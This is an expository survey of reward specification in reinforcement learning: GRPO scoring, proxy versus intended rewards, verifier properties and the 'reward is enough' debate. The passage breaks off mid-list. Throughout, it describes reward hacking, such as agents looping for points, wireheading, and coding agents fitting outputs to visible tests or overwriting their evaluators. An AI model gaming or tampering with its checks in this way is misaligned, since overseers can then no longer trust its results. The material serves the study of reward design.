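# Reward Specification for Artificial Agents: Measurable, Verifiable and Robust Objectives

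## How a reward steers an agent, and the ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and poker, to control data-centre cooling and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and programming. In each case somebody had to write the scoring rule or choose the instrument that produces the score. That choice, called the reward specification, determines what the training reinforces, which is sometimes very different from what the designer intended.

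*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The environment can be a maze, a road or a folder of source code. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. The return is the total of those numbers over a whole attempt, though many systems discount later rewards. Because most tasks involve chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many attempts.

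A reward function therefore ranks policies by expected return. Brad Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends looking at this ranking before thinking about learning, and gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid. If the agent loses one point for every step until it arrives, its return is minus the travel time, and the fastest route ranks first. Suppose the designer instead gives one point for each step towards the goal and nothing for any other step. The top-ranked policy then never reaches the goal, because the agent can earn a point every second move indefinitely by stepping back and forward, while arriving would end the rewards.

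The intended reward is the score the designer would give if they knew and counted everything that matters, and it determines how the designer would rank policies. Nobody can compute it in practice, so training uses a proxy reward, such as a game score, a set of tests or another model's rating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when the proxy fails to preserve the intended reward's ranking. The ranking matters more than the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

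### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method now common for language models, shows how the order turns into behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a single step into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating.

Take a mathematics problem with a known solution. The current policy produces eight separate answers. A checker gives 1 to each answer that matches the solution and 0 to the rest, and two match. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

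$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Rounding aside, the eight advantages add up to zero. (This follows the formula in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), which averages the squared deviations over the whole group. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gets +1.62 and −0.54, which doesn't change the argument.)

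The update then changes the network's adjustable numbers, written θ:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, G is the group size (eight) and η is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction to move θ to make answer y_i more probable. A positive advantage moves θ in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way, so the two passing answers, and others like them, become more likely. Working systems also limit the size of each change, and often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy.

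This arithmetic doesn't account for how the agent reached an answer or whether the checker judged it correctly. A lucky guess earns the same +1.73 as a sound derivation. GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers.

The policy learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers pass or all eight fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N answers is mixed as 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N, where p is the probability that the policy passes. For eight answers, this is about 90% when p = 0.25 but under 8% when p = 0.01. A problem that the policy never solves never produces a mixed group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*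 (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, since learning concentrates on prompts at the edge of what the policy can do.

A reward can therefore be accurate and still train an agent poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions using a search tool. One version of the reward gave credit only for an answer that matched the reference word for word, while two others gave partial credit for overlapping words. After equal amounts of training, the all-or-nothing reward came last in each of three repetitions, even when the researchers counted only exact matches. This is probably because it often gave every attempt the same score of zero, so training could not favor the better ones. Partial credit does not always help, however. Jayadas and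 colleagues also discuss an experiment on larger models in which a naive version of partial credit did worse than exact matching because the policy stopped giving final answers.

### Four faults

A reward steers an agent in the same way whether the reward is good or bad. It can fail because the rule scores the wrong thing, the measurement is inaccurate, or the agent alters the measurement. Even when the reward is correct throughout training, the agent can learn something other than what was rewarded.

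The textbook example of a rule that scores the wrong thing is Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, whose designer measures its performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent can maximise that amount by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Every measurement is accurate, since the machine did collect the dirt each time. Russell and Norvig suggest instead awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a deduction for noise and electricity. More generally, they recommend scoring the state of the world one wants rather than the behaviour one expects will produce it.

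Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) retold the story in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate a limit of proof. Even when engineers can prove that a system meets its written requirement, they cannot prove in the same way that the requirement is a good one, because nobody has a separate formal statement of "desirable" to compare it with.

The best-known real case is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained on the video game CoastRunners, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game instead awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that these points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over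 three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored 20% more, on average, than human players. DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way and meant to make the final goal easier to learn, but which in this case changed the best policy. The agent on the grid, rewarded for each step towards its goal, has the same problem.

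The same fault occurs beyond old video games, in published research on self-driving cars. Anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. But if a reward function gives one point per stretch of road and subtracts one for a collision, a drive of four stretches that ends in a crash totals +3, while staying parked totals 0. Knox and colleagues compared these two outcomes under nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return.

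Measurement error can make a reward wrong even when the rule is exactly right. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A more ordinary example is a mathematics checker that compares text character by character and rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

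The harm such errors do depends on their pattern. Rad and colleagues show that when errors are random, the direction of learning depends on one number: J = 1 − (share of right answers rejected) − (share of wrong answers accepted). A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7, and in their model the policy still improves, only more slowly. At J = 0 the policy drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. Their experiments on Python programming tasks reproduced the turning point at zero. However, errors are not random when an agent can seek them out. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

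An agent that alters the measurement creates a fault in its reward instead of finding one. In the extreme form, described by Everitt and colleagues, an agent hijacks its reward channel and sends itself the maximum. A more ordinary example is a coding agent that edits the test file. One experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review let a small language model overwrite the program that evaluated it. The rate of cheating reached 99.9%, and the model solved 1.2% of the tasks at the first attempt. Russell and Norvig had warned of a related danger, that an agent scored on its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. They insisted on scoring the environment instead.

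An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, as the designers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, so the reward did not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) defines this fault as one in which the system, in a new situation, can still achieve the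 intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal.

Researchers classify these failures differently. Everitt and colleagues group the boat, the shower and the hijacked channel as "reward corruption", whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering as something close to the coin problem. Whether a failure is a wrong rule or a wrong measurement also depends on what the designer intended. A correct answer reached through faulty steps deserves its reward if only the final answer counts. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi observe, the same answer is an accepted error, a wrong result that the verifier passes. The distinctions still matter because the failures need different repairs. A better-worded rule won't stop an agent with write access to its tests from changing them, and no rewording of the coin reward would have helped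 in CoinRun.

### A coding agent scored by tests

A proxy reward and the intended reward can diverge during training. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent receives a bug report and a set of tests that it can read. The proxy reward is 1 if the agent's code passes those tests and 0 if not. The intended reward is 1 if the code fixes the bug for the people who use the software. The agent can try to fix the bug, or it can tailor its code to the visible tests, for instance by returning the expected output for each test input.

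| Approach | Passes the visible tests (proxy reward) | Is right (intended reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine repair | 60% | 60% |
| Code fitted to the tests | 90% | 10% |

The fitted code scores highest on the proxy and lowest on the intended reward. Of every 100 fitted attempts, 90 pass and at most 10 are right, so at least 80 are wrong but accepted.

If the policy uses each approach half the time, a typical group of eight has four attempts of each kind and six passes. The mean reward is 0.75, so a pass has an advantage of about +0.58 and a failure about −1.73. The average advantage of a genuine repair is then 0.6 × 0.58 − 0.4 × 1.73, or about −0.35, and that of fitted code is about +0.35. Training therefore gradually moves the policy away from repairing bugs. If it ends up fitting the tests every time, its pass rate will have risen from 75% to 90%, which looks like progress when only the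 proxy is measured, while the share of correct code will have fallen from 35% to 10%. Researchers call a proxy hackable when raising it can lower the intended reward in this way.

Real test suites are better than the invented one, but they also pass some wrong solutions. SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports on which developers compare coding agents, counts a bug as solved when the project's tests pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of the passing solutions it examined were wrong. Among the solutions they found suspicious, the researchers confirmed that 22 were wrong, and half of those would have passed all of the developers' own tests.

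## The properties asked of a good reward

The tests behind SWE-bench accept some wrong repairs, but they run quickly and apply the same checks to every attempt. An expert reviewer would probably catch more of the errors but take far longer. Deciding which makes the better reward requires criteria, and researchers have proposed several lists of desirable properties. Much of their content can be grouped into four requirements: a training system can measure the score, somebody (ideally the agent) can verify success, the score still measures the same thing in new circumstances, and it stays reliable when an agent optimises hard against it.

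### Measuring and verifying success

A reward is measurable if the training system can compute it from what it observes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts Atari games, which have a built-in score, with tasks such as answering emails or running a business, which have no built-in reward function.

A measurable reward can depend only on what the training system records about an attempt, such as a log of test results. If o is everything recorded, the reward is some function r(o). When two attempts leave identical records but deserve different intended rewards, every such function gives them the same score and is wrong about at least one. A repair that slowly leaks memory, for example, can produce the same test log as one that doesn't. Changing r cannot separate them, so the designer has to record more, perhaps by running the program for a week.

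Verifiability is a stronger property than measurability. A result is verifiable if some procedure that is practical to run during training can correctly accept or reject it. A user's star rating for a program is measurable, but it doesn't establish that the code works.

The effort needed to check a solution varies widely between tasks. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares it with the effort needed to solve the task. A Sudoku puzzle is much faster to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Testing a diet of only bison and broccoli would take years, though proposing it takes seconds. Designers can sometimes make checking easier by preparing in advance, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark.

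Self-verification means that the agent does the checking itself, without a person's judgement. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. A Sudoku program can check its own work completely, because the rules determine whether a grid is correct. A coding agent can run the tests it sees, but users may still encounter the bug even if the code passes those tests.

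Self-verification is dangerous when the agent's opinion of its work is also its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) sets out conditions under which an agent gets strictly more reward by controlling the reward channel than by working on the task. A model that grades its own essays and trains on those grades can do this by raising the grade without improving the essay. Self-verification is much safer when the agent runs the check but cannot decide the result.

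### Verifying the agent and validating the specification

Engineers also use "verification" in a narrower sense, for showing that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that the specification is the right one. Russell and colleagues phrase the distinction as "Did I build the system right?" versus "Did I build the right system?"

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". An agent with such a proof can still fail its users if φ is false in their environment or ψ is not what they want. Suppose somebody proves that a repaired function sorts every list from smallest to largest, provided that the list contains only numbers. The function may still return an error for users who sort names, because their lists violate φ. It will also return the wrong order for users who want the largest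 item first, because ψ specifies the opposite order.

Engineers can verify a great deal by mathematical proof. They have proved, for example, that seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, meets its formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. Validation has no equivalent because there is no formal statement of what people want, so designers have to rely on examples, experience and other people's judgement.

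Designers can still look for known mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer eight simple sanity checks for flaws in reward functions. One such check is whether the reward function scores a parked car above one that crashes halfway to its destination. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe another common flaw. People write their beliefs about how best to reach a goal into the reward, so the agent earns credit for the means as well as the end. The targets along the CoastRunners course had this effect.

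Validation is laborious even for something as concrete as a bug report. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds training tasks from real changes to software projects. It keeps a set of tests only if they fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. This shows that the tests distinguish those two programs, but not that they match the written task. Some tests checked functions unrelated to the task, and some expected a spelling mistake in the output. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions that the agent could not read.

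The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, then built an AI judge to find such tasks and compared its judgments with human labels. They measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses. The best F1 scores were about 95 out of 100 for judging whether the instructions were clear and 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instructions. Even tests that match the instructions perfectly may miss conventions and expectations that the project's maintainers never wrote down.

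### New circumstances and hard optimisation

A reward is distribution-invariant if it still ranks behaviour correctly in situations unlike those it was designed for. The "distribution" is the range of situations an agent meets and how often it meets each. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual failure. The designer thinks of some training scenarios and makes sure the reward works in those. The agent then encounters something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, where maximising the same reward leads to unwanted behaviour.

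Passing the project's tests, for example, may be a good reward in a project whose tests cover every feature. The same reward means much less in a project with few tests, where an agent might pass by deleting the feature that contains the bug. CoinRun differs because reaching the coin was still the right thing to reward after the researchers moved it.

A reward is robust to optimisation if it stays accurate on the outputs that an agent finds by pursuing it. Accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee this. Imagine a judge that marks 99% of a model's answers correctly, but gives its highest marks to the remaining 1%, which are wrong. Somebody who takes one answer at random gets a bad one 1% of the time. Now suppose a program generates 300 answers and keeps the one with the highest mark. A bad answer wins whenever the batch contains at least one, and the probability of that is

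$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The judge is as accurate as before, but picking the highest-scoring answers now picks out the ones it has mistakenly scored too high. Training has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

Systems that learn their reward function while they act, for instance by asking people questions, need a further kind of robustness. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. A weaker property, unriggability, means that the agent cannot push the learned reward in a chosen direction on average. The paper mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but has an incentive to tell the user the password.

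### The published lists

The earliest of the well-known statements on reward design is a single principle, the "reward engineering principle", which Daniel Dewey presented in 2014 at the AAAI symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. According to this principle, as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult.

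In *Reward engineering* (2016), Paul Christiano borrowed Dewey's term for research that replaces a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient proxy. He asked how an overseer who is smarter than the agent should score a record of the agent's behaviour, so that an agent that learns to score highly also behaves well. The overseer can use any available tools, with little regard for the resources they require.

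The problem remains hard even with such a generous overseer. An agent asked to draw an original picture might copy an existing one and change a few details. It needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer might have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. The agent knows something about its answer that the overseer doesn't. As one remedy, Christiano considers letting the overseer see how the agent produced the answer.

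Wei gives five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- it is possible to check many solutions at once
- the result of the check correlates tightly with the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked by degree, instead of only being right or wrong.

The Qwen Team asks that a good reward be scalable, faithful and robust. Scalability means the score takes few enough resources to produce that it can be used in training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the score reflects. Robustness means the score stays faithful on varied and adversarial inputs and as the policy gets stronger.

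The two lists overlap on scalability, since a verifier scales when its checks are fast and run in parallel. Wei's tight correlation also resembles faithfulness, but Wei's list has no counterpart to robustness. Tight correlation doesn't guarantee robustness, because a judge like the one in the example above can correlate very well with quality until something selects for its mistakes.

The lists also have different purposes. Wei uses the five properties to predict which tasks AI will solve. That is a claim about what developers can train, and it leaves open whether anyone wants the result. The points in CoastRunners were exact, immediate and finely graded, and training raised them. If a good solution means a high score, the game has all five properties. But OpenAI's researchers wanted a good race, and Wei's first condition assumes that people have already settled what counts as a good solution.

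The Qwen Team is more pessimistic, claiming that most existing verifiers have only two of its three properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are scalable and more faithful than tests, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

This rule of thumb is useful but unproven, and it overrates some verifiers. The team describes coding agents that pass tests by looking up the published fix or altering the tests, and Christiano's copied picture could get past an expert. A verifier's position can also change, since the team reports that filtering and monitoring greatly reduced the coding agents' cheating in its own training. The team supports its view that no verifier will be perfect by citing Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide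 a non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. The theorem supports this view less than it seems to, because engineers only need to check particular programs, and seL4 shows that they sometimes can.

Other researchers leave intent aside and ask how well a reward helps an agent learn. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues) distinguishes between using a reward to define the task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that lead the agent towards a solution. These two jobs often conflict. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Allievi, Stone and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Agents struggle to learn from such a reward, so experts replace it with a denser one found by trial and error. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou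 and Littman, 2022) points out that many reward functions have the same optimal behaviour, but agents learn faster from some than from others.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) names three desirable properties for such a replacement. It should be informative, meaning that it speeds up learning, and interpretable, so that people can understand and debug it. It should also have invariance, which in this literature means that the best policies under the new reward are also best under the original one. This differs from distribution invariance because it compares two rewards on one task instead of one reward across many situations.

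Potential-based shaping is a standard way to get this kind of invariance. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and adds the change in that number to the original reward:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here a is the action, s′ is the state that follows and γ is the discount on later rewards. In the grid from earlier, suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the number of steps left to the goal. A step closer then earns a bonus of 1 and a step away earns a penalty of 1, so walking back and forth gains nothing. Every route that reaches the goal collects the same total bonus, so the fastest route still scores highest. The guarantee is only that shaping preserves the behaviour the original reward favours, so if that behaviour is wrong, the agent will learn it sooner.

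Devidze compares six families of existing methods, and none has all three properties. Plain success-or-failure rewards lack informativeness, hand-written rewards for subgoals lack invariance, and potential-based shaping is hard to interpret because it attaches a number to everything the agent might do. The Qwen Team makes a similar claim, but the two lists concern different trade-offs. A reward could be informative, interpretable and invariant in Devidze's sense and still faithfully reproduce a bad specification.

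### Three rewards for one coding agent

The designer of the coding agent in the earlier example could replace the visible tests with hidden tests that the agent cannot read, a language model that grades the code, or a survey asking the user a month later whether they are satisfied. The entries below are judgements about a typical set-up, not measurements.

| Criterion | Hidden tests | Model judge | User's later satisfaction |
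|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes, usually within minutes | Yes, within seconds, but grades may vary between runs | Slowly, and many users never reply |
| Verifies success | Only for behaviour that the tests cover | Partly: it can assess more than tests do, but makes mistakes | Partly: users notice failures, but not hidden faults |
| Agent can check it alone | No, though it can write its own tests | Partly, if it can consult the same judge | No |
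| Keeps its meaning in new circumstances | Poorly where tests are few or out of date | Uncertain on unfamiliar kinds of code | Fairly well, since users judge the software in use |
| Robust to optimisation | Fairly, if the agent cannot reach the tests or the published fix | Weak against a policy that learns what impresses the judge | Fairly, but an agent could learn to please users or conceal faults |

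Improving one property of a reward can weaken another. For example, hiding the tests makes the reward more robust, because the agent can no longer return expected outputs that it has read. But an honest agent also can't check its work against the tests.

The Qwen Team regards users as the most faithful verifiers, and relatively robust ones because they judge whether the software is useful to them. But a month is far too long to wait between training steps. A sensible designer would probably run tests on every attempt, use a judge for the attempts that pass, and occasionally use user reports to check whether the tests and the judge still reflect what people want.

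### How easy measurements crowd out the rest

Combining rewards doesn't help with qualities that none of them measures, and training can make those qualities worse. Economists have studied the same problem in employees. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Its explanation starts from the fact that most jobs have several parts.

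A simplified version of their model has a teacher who spends t₁ hours preparing pupils for tests and t₂ hours encouraging creativity. The school can measure only the test preparation, so it pays a wage w plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of it. The effort costs the teacher an amount C that depends on the total hours. The teacher therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

$$w + b\,t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

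Moving an hour from creativity to test preparation leaves the teacher's total effort unchanged and raises the pay by b. With any bonus above zero, the teacher therefore does best by spending no time on creativity (t₂ = 0). Without a bonus, the teacher has no reason to prefer either activity and can divide the time as the school wishes. If the school needs both, and the teacher will work reasonable hours for a salary alone, the school does better paying only the salary than adding a bonus of any size.

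The effect is seldom this complete, because real teachers care about their pupils and the two activities don't compete for every hour, but the practical advice still holds. The Nobel Prize website's summary of Holmström's work says that weak incentives overall may be best when some tasks are hard to monitor. Holmström described this difficulty in a talk reported by MIT Sloan, saying that "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder". VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes an alternative to weak incentives, which is to split the job so that one teacher gets a bonus for mathematics results and teaches only mathematics, while another gets a salary for the work that is harder to measure.

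For a coding agent, passing the tests corresponds to test preparation, and writing clear, secure code corresponds to creativity. Whether training on tests makes the code worse depends on whether these two goals conflict. If clearer code is also easier to get through the tests, training may improve both. But if the quickest way to pass is to write convoluted code full of special cases, even a small reward for passing pushes the policy towards writing it.

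The fixed salary has no exact equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a policy learns nothing when every output earns the same reward. The closest equivalent is probably a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, provided that model already writes decent code.

### Where the views part

Few researchers would object to any of these properties. They disagree about how many a designer can realistically achieve and whether a reward with all of them would be enough.

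One question is how many important tasks have outcomes that a program can check, and whether the agent can do the checking. If most do, or soon will, there is good reason to work on better verifiers. Another question is whether any fixed reward can stay accurate as agents optimise it harder, or whether designers must keep replacing it. Researchers also disagree about what an agent should do in a situation the designer never considered. It could keep maximising the reward as written, or it could treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and act cautiously where that evidence is lacking.

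The properties in all these lists concern a reward's scores or how quickly an agent learns from it. Some researchers think a reward should also be judged by the motives it produces, since two agents with identical scores in training may have different goals. In CoinRun, for example, the scores were correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal.

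## The view that a checkable outcome is enough

The most optimistic view of reward specification holds that a checkable outcome is enough. If a designer can reliably tell whether an agent achieved a goal, then training on that result should produce whatever skills the goal requires, including skills that nobody thought to reward separately. On this view, the main work left is to make more goals checkable.

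The theoretical basis for this view is the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

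### One simple reward, many abilities

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) instead makes a claim about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing one of those goals. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Perception, memory and social intelligence don't need separate rewards, because the squirrel needs all three to avoid going hungry.

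The best evidence for this view comes from Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. DeepMind's AlphaZero program received a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. By maximising that reward, it learned all these skills together and found new opening sequences.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter for intelligence. They imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation. The example supports their claim about ability, but almost nobody wants an agent devoted to collecting pebbles, so a designer still has to find a reward for something people do want.

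Some critics reject even the claim about ability. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation cannot explain knowledge, language or imitation, and that the hypothesis largely repeats radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with behaviourism and replied that reinforcement learning differs because it lets an agent build and use an internal state. This dispute matters less to a designer than it seems, because rewards could be an excellent way to train machines even if they explain animal minds badly.

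### Consequences instead of opinions

Developers have often trained language models on expert ratings of answers that no one has yet acted on. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton recommend grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions in its environment. A language tutor's reward could be the pupil's exam results, and a materials scientist's could be the simulated tensile strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards. Somebody who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is measuring a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is prejudging the result.

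Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* makes the boldest prediction, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. For solvable problems with all five of the properties described earlier, Wei expects this within the next few years. Wei reasons that fast, accurate checks allow a neural network to make many updates, each containing a lot of information. The main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Overfitting, normally a fault in machine learning, does no harm here because people only want the answer to that one problem.

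The words "possible to solve" make the prediction hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem was impossible. The prediction is more useful as a forecast of where progress will be fastest. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable at tasks that are easy to verify.

These arguments also differ on how long a check can take. Wei wants checks that take seconds, while many of the consequences that Silver and Sutton want to measure take months to appear. Their health assistant would follow a user's sleep and activity for a long time, and they acknowledge that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight. If Wei is right about why checking helps, grounded rewards should work best where consequences appear quickly, as in software and mathematics.

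### The record in mathematics

Mathematics has an unusually good checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a user builds a proof with commands called tactics, and a program called the kernel then verifies it. The kernel accepts only valid steps, whereas a language model might accept a false proof that seems persuasive.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. The agent loses one point for each tactic it applies until it completes the proof or runs out of time, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into parts that the agent must complete separately, only the longest part counts. If one part takes three tactics and another takes five, the return from that point is −5 instead of −8.

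The team needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so it trained a language model to translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations could be inaccurate without spoiling the training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The main phase of reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

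At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score, but it needed days of computation, while contestants get only hours.

An agent learns nothing from a pass-or-fail check on a problem it never solves. AlphaProof therefore generates variants of the hardest problems, some of them simpler, and trains on those first. On two sets of difficult competition problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search without the extra training.

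Similar methods have since become common. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, trains a language model to write whole proofs and rewards it based on whether Lean accepts them. Its developers chose statements that a model could prove in an eighth to a half of its attempts. With 24 attempts at each statement, even the hardest has about a 96% chance of producing both passes and failures, which group-based training needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a simple success signal on completed proofs as the typical reward in this field.

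In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any group of referees could have read in a day, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day.

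This record is strong evidence for part of the view. Reinforcement learning against a reliable check took AlphaProof well beyond the human proofs it started from. But AlphaProof also relied on earlier training, first on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs. The Riemann proof is also better evidence for the value of a trusted checker than for any particular training method. Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

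As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and assumptions, but experts still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they meant. They can do this for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agree closely on what it is.

### Can one number express any goal?

The view also assumes that a single number can represent whatever the designer wants. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, among those that have shaped the field. Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly when it is true.

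They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything that an agent observes and does during an attempt. Because the results of actions are often uncertain, the preferences must also cover gambles between histories. Four of the conditions they require come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
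- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: somebody who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if somebody ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, there are some odds at which a gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

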